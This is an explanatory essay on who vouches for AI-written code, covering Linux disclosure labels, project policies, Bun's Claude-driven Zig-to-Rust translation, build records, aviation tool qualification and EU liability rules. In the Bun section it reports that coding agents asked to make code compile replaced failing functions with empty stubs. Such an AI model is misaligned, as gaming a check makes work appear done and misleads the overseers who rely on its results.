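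For part of 2026, Linux also required a label, an "Assisted-by" line that named the AI model a contributor had used. In July, Brauner complained in *simplify attribution* (2026) that naming the model gave software companies free advertising and told people little, and the project shortened the line to "Assisted-by: LLM". At least one maintainer was already deleting the line from patches before accepting them. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reported that by October about 10 per cent of the 18,533 changes in the next version of Linux carried the label. But developers believed that people were using AI far more widely. Some contributors had never heard of the rule, and others ignored it. The current rules no longer mention the label.

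Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, thinks that developers should understand their code and that it doesn't matter which tools they use. He suggested sarcastically that the project should ban compilers too, so that people would have to prove they understood their programs. The comparison between compilers and models is only partly fair, because programmers who use a compiler maintain the source code rather than the compiler's output. A patch written by a model is itself source code, and people will have to maintain it for years.

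Dropping the label also has a drawback. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that when serious defects appear, nobody will easily be able to tell whether AI wrote the faulty code. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, and have suggested that she explain this in the accompanying message. But unlike a label, such a message does not become part of the code's permanent history.

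| Project | AI-written code | What the human submitter must do |
|---|---|---|
| Zig (2025) | Banned | Write the patch without AI |
| NetBSD (2024) | Banned without the core team's written approval | Check that the licence allows the project to use it |
| QEMU (2025) | Banned | Certify the origin of the patch |
| QEMU (proposed in May 2026) | Allowed for tests, documentation, mechanical changes and small fixes | Sign off, explain the change and record what AI did |
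| LLVM | Allowed | Read all of it, label it and answer questions about it |
| Linux | Allowed | Review all of it, sign off and take full responsibility |

In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined 1,000 popular projects and found 118 with a policy on AI contributions. Of these, 78 per cent allow AI-written code, 51 per cent require contributors to disclose it and 74 per cent require human oversight. Some policies explicitly divide the responsibility. The developers of uv, a tool for Python programmers, hold contributors responsible for the code they publish and themselves responsible for the code they merge.

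### Whether signing improves the code

A contributor can promise to review a patch and then barely look at it. The rules would still give the project someone to blame, but users also want to know whether the code is better.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), by Watanabe and colleagues, examined 567 patches that people had made with Claude Code for 157 projects. Maintainers accepted about 84 per cent of them, somewhat less than for patches written by people, and just over half of the accepted ones needed no further changes. The models used are now old. Acceptance also measures only what a maintainer thought at the time, and it cannot separate the effect of the person who submitted the patch from the quality of the model.

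Later defects would be better evidence, and Linux has most of the records needed to count them. When developers repair a bug, they usually name the earlier change that caused it. Researchers could wait a year and then check whether the roughly 1,850 changes labelled as AI-assisted needed repairs more often than similar unlabelled changes. If 5 per cent of the unlabelled changes needed a repair, the same rate would mean about 93 among the labelled ones, and 140 would be a clear warning. The comparison would be flawed because people who follow the labelling rule are probably more careful than average, and many unlabelled changes also involved AI. It also couldn't test whether having someone answer for the code makes a difference, since every change in Linux has a signatory.

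A project could test whether a signatory helps by asking a random half of the people who submit AI-written patches to explain them to a maintainer first, then counting the bugs that turn up in each group. No such study appears to exist yet. Hora and Robbes studied the text of policies and did not measure defects.

The case that signatories protect reviewers is stronger. Suppose a patch takes two hours to write by hand and one hour to review. With an AI system that writes a patch in five minutes, one person could submit 24 patches in two hours and create 24 hours of work for reviewers. If she had to spend an hour reading each patch before submitting it, she could submit fewer than two in that time. This rule would help reviewers even if her reading never caught a mistake.

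LLVM gives this as the main purpose of its policy, which describes patches that take more effort to review than they are worth as "extractive". In January 2026 the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for security reports after AI-generated reports of imaginary bugs had taken up much of their time. LLVM also bars contributors from using AI on the easy problems it sets aside for beginners, because those problems are meant to help people learn.

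Contributors can also make a patch easier to check. LLVM's example is a patch that came with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler's changes to a program preserve its meaning. With that proof, a reviewer needs to rely much less on the contributor's word. Linux's maintainers have begun to use AI for some of the reviewing. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that they run several models on each patch to weed out problems that a model has invented. That should reduce false alarms, but the models may still overlook the same bugs.

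### What the tests and the engineer vouched for in Bun

Nobody could have read every line of the new version of Bun before using it. Bun is a program for running JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from Zig into Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. The original had 535,496 lines, and the translation took 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year, and that the AI work would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Most of what anyone knows about the translation comes from Sumner, who had an interest in the result because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude.

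Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and they recorded the rules in a guide. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. For each file, one copy wrote the translation and two others looked for mistakes. The reviewers saw the new code but not the translator's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong. They caught, for example, a piece of code that compiled but would have released the same memory twice.

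The agents sometimes misunderstood the task itself. When Sumner asked them to make the code compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty ones. He changed the instructions so that the reviewers would reject such workarounds. He generally preferred to fix the process that produced a mistake rather than the code.

Bun's tests were unusually good evidence because people had built them up for the old version, and because they were written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they could run on either version. On one version of Linux, they made about 1.39 million comparisons between what Bun did and what it should do. Sumner merged the translation only after every test had passed on all six kinds of computer. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and he confirmed that they were running. The passing tests were therefore evidence that the new Bun did the same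 as the old one in every situation its developers had thought to test.

By early July people had found 19 faults that the translation introduced, all of which the team repaired. Two of them show how a fault can get past so many tests:

- Zig always carries out the instructions inside a check called `assert`. Rust's `debug_assert!` looks almost the same, but Rust removes it, and everything inside it, from the finished product. One such check contained an instruction that Bun needed for updating a web page while its author edited it. The version for developers worked, and the version for users did not.
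- Claude left a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048. This reduced the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Small projects worked normally, and some large ones crashed.

Nineteen faults is about one for every 28,000 lines of the original, which is remarkably low. The count includes only faults people noticed within eight weeks, but the new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one.

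Sumner's review covered less of the code than the tests did. The change added about a million lines, which would take a person 2,000 hours to read at 500 lines an hour, or about a year of full-time work. Sumner read a good deal of the old and new code side by side, but he mostly checked that the AI reviewers were catching real differences and that the agents were following the guide. He could vouch for the method and the samples he had read, and he relied on the tests for the rest.

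*Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) recommends something similar for all work by coding agents. Since people can't inspect everything the agents write, they should inspect the evidence that it is good, such as the reasons for important decisions and the doubts that remain. Aleti and colleagues offer no data showing that this works, and it is also risky when an agent chooses which evidence people see. Sumner avoided part of that risk because the most important evidence came from tests that the agents had not written.

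He could also do the other jobs of an author better than most people who use agents. The translation follows the original so closely that, in his view, anyone who understood the Zig code will understand the Rust. He had written the first version of Bun, so he already knew how it fitted together. A person who asks an agent for a completely new program has no old version to compare it with and no prior knowledge of how it fits together.

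Sumner's team also kept checking the code after he merged it on 14 May. At that point he was confident enough to commit to the new version but not to release it to everyone. The team ran 11 rounds of security review and fed random input about 100 billion times to the parts of Bun that read files. On 17 June Anthropic began to use the new Bun inside Claude Code, which put its own product at risk before the general release. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found the unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, so readers need not rely on Sumner's word that Claude Code was using it.

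### Records of how a program was made

Most users of Bun download a finished program rather than the source code that Sumner's team tested. They need some assurance that the two correspond. A signed build record gives them this in four steps:

1. A build service fetches a particular version of the source code and compiles it on a clean machine.
2. It calculates the program's digital fingerprint, a short number that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file.
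3. It writes a record of the fingerprint, the version of the source code and the instructions it followed.
4. It signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can use a matching public key to confirm that the record came from this service and that nobody has changed it since.

A user calculates the fingerprint of her copy and compares it with the one in the record. If they match, she knows which source code the service claims to have used. A standard called SLSA grades such records. The first level requires only that a record exist, and the second requires the build service to sign it. The third also requires the service to keep one customer's build from interfering with another's or reaching the secret signing key.

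She still has to trust the build service. *Reproducible builds* remove most of that need. Developers make the same source code and tools produce a bit-for-bit identical program every time, so strangers can each build it and compare the results. This takes work because compilers often insert details that vary between builds, such as the date, a folder name or a list of files in whatever order the machine supplied them. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, has made most of its packages reproducible.

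These methods show where a program came from, but a program with an accurate record can still be bad. A sorting program that returns an empty list for every input could have a perfect build record. Build records are useful against tampering that happens after people have reviewed the source code. They would have made it harder to hide part of the xz backdoor only in the release files, but the attacker was a maintainer and could have put all of it in the source code.

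AI adds an earlier step, from a person's request to the source code, that is much harder to record. The same request may produce different code tomorrow, and the company may have withdrawn the model by next year, so nobody can repeat the step to check it. Linux asked contributors to record it with an "Assisted-by" label, but most apparently did not. An AI company could sign a record of everything its model wrote, but programmers edit and combine such code before submitting it. People can usually expect a rough record at most, which would still make a partial recall possible.

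### Code generators in aircraft

Aircraft makers have used programs to write flight software for decades. Their main standard, DO-178C, sorts software by what could happen if it fails, from level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. At the higher levels, the company applying for approval must do more checks and have someone other than the developer carry out many of them.

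Suppose an engineer draws a diagram of how the flaps should respond to the pilot, and a code generator turns it into a program. If the company checks the program in full against its requirements, as it would a program written by a person, it needs no special evidence about the generator. To skip some of the checks, such as reading through the generated code, the company must first *qualify* the generator, which means showing that people can rely on its output for this purpose. A companion standard, DO-330, sets out how to do this at five levels, of which TQL-1 is the strictest.

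| Level of the flight software | Tool that writes it | Checking tool whose results also replace other work | Tool that only checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (failure could be catastrophic) | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B (hazardous) | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C (major) | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D (minor) | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A generator for level A software has to meet almost the same demands as the software itself, because its mistakes could end up in the aircraft. A tool that only checks software can miss an error but can't introduce one, so the demands on it are lighter. The supplier usually provides most of the evidence, including the generator's requirements, design and tests. The aircraft company has to show that this evidence covers how it uses the tool, and the authority accepts the qualification for that project only. If a fault in the generator causes an accident, the company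 can't excuse itself by blaming the supplier.

Qualifying a language model as a generator would be very difficult. The supplier would have to specify what the model should produce for every permitted input and test it against that specification, but people value language models because they accept almost any request. Each new version would also need new evidence. An aircraft company could more easily fully check the code a model writes and qualify some of the tools that do the checking. This is close to the view that a mechanical check is enough, except that a company has to defend its choice of checks to a regulator.

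The standard is much weaker against mistakes in the requirements. Boeing's 737 MAX had a system that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The system relied on one sensor at a time. That sensor failed on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and the resulting crashes killed 346 people. The software largely did what its requirements specified. Boeing answered for the crashes by agreeing in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the regulator about the system. But the company had known all along that a crash could cost it billions, and this had not prevented the mistake.

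### What the new EU liability rules cover

Regulators inspect few programs before use, so users depend more on the legal remedies available afterwards. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets an injured person claim compensation from the manufacturer without showing that anyone was careless. She must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her harm.

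The directive treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a device, as a download or as an online service. A company that develops a program, or sells it under its own name, counts as the manufacturer whether its employees or an AI system wrote the code. For this kind of harm the directive largely closes the gap that worried Matthias, because the victim can claim even if nobody could have foreseen what the machine would do.

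The directive does not cover free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Suppose volunteers write a free data-compression library, and a company builds it into a heart monitor that it sells to patients. If a fault in the library makes the monitor miss a heart attack, the patient can claim from the company but not from the volunteers. The company therefore has a reason to examine free code before using it, including code written by a volunteer's AI agent.

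The rules on evidence may matter most for programs that nobody has read, because the company selling one can't defend itself by saying that nobody is able to find the fault. A court can order a company to disclose relevant documents, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

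Companies have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though countries may restrict this defence. A company could not use it merely because nobody there had read the code. Companies also remain liable for defects that appear after the sale if they could have prevented them, for example with a security update.

The directive leaves out many of the losses that bad software causes. Only individuals can claim, so a bank or a hospital would have to rely on its contract with the supplier. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use only for work, and the loss of personal files. The directive does not help the customers whom the shopkeeper's billing program overcharged, because they lost only money. It does not help a mathematician who builds on a false theorem either.

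### Whether liability gives a reason to rely on software beforehand

A patient deciding whether to use a heart monitor wants it to work, and a right to compensation does not make that monitor more likely to work. Someone who thinks trust must rest on evidence about the artifact can fairly object that the directive supplies none. The usual reply is that companies take more care when they have to pay for their mistakes, and patients can count on that care in advance.

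This reply has the same limit as the threat of blame for an author, because a company saves little by taking care if people are unlikely to find its errors and prove their claims. The directive's rules on evidence make victims more likely to succeed, which gives companies more reason to take care before anything goes wrong.

Liability also gives a company with few assets much less reason to be careful. Suppose a monitor's software has a 1 per cent chance of containing a defect for which victims could claim €20 million in total. An extra review that halves that chance would save a large company €100,000 on average. A company with only €1 million cannot pay more than that, so the same review would save it only €5,000 on average. AI makes this problem more common, since one person with a coding agent can now sell software that once required a large company.

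Insurance can help because an insurer has to pay when the company can't, so it has a reason to examine the software. Other people can then infer something about what it found from the price it charges. If it charges €5,000 for a year's cover of up to €20 million, it presumably thinks the chance of paying the full amount is below one in 4,000. The patient could have this evidence about the software before she buys the monitor, and it comes from someone who would lose money by being wrong.

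Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and they have few for software that AI systems wrote. They also depend on most customers not having accidents at the same time. If thousands of companies use code from one model, a mistake the model repeats could affect them all in the same week. An insurer might therefore refuse cover even for a program that is probably safe, or charge a high price that reflects the insurer's uncertainty more than the program's risk.
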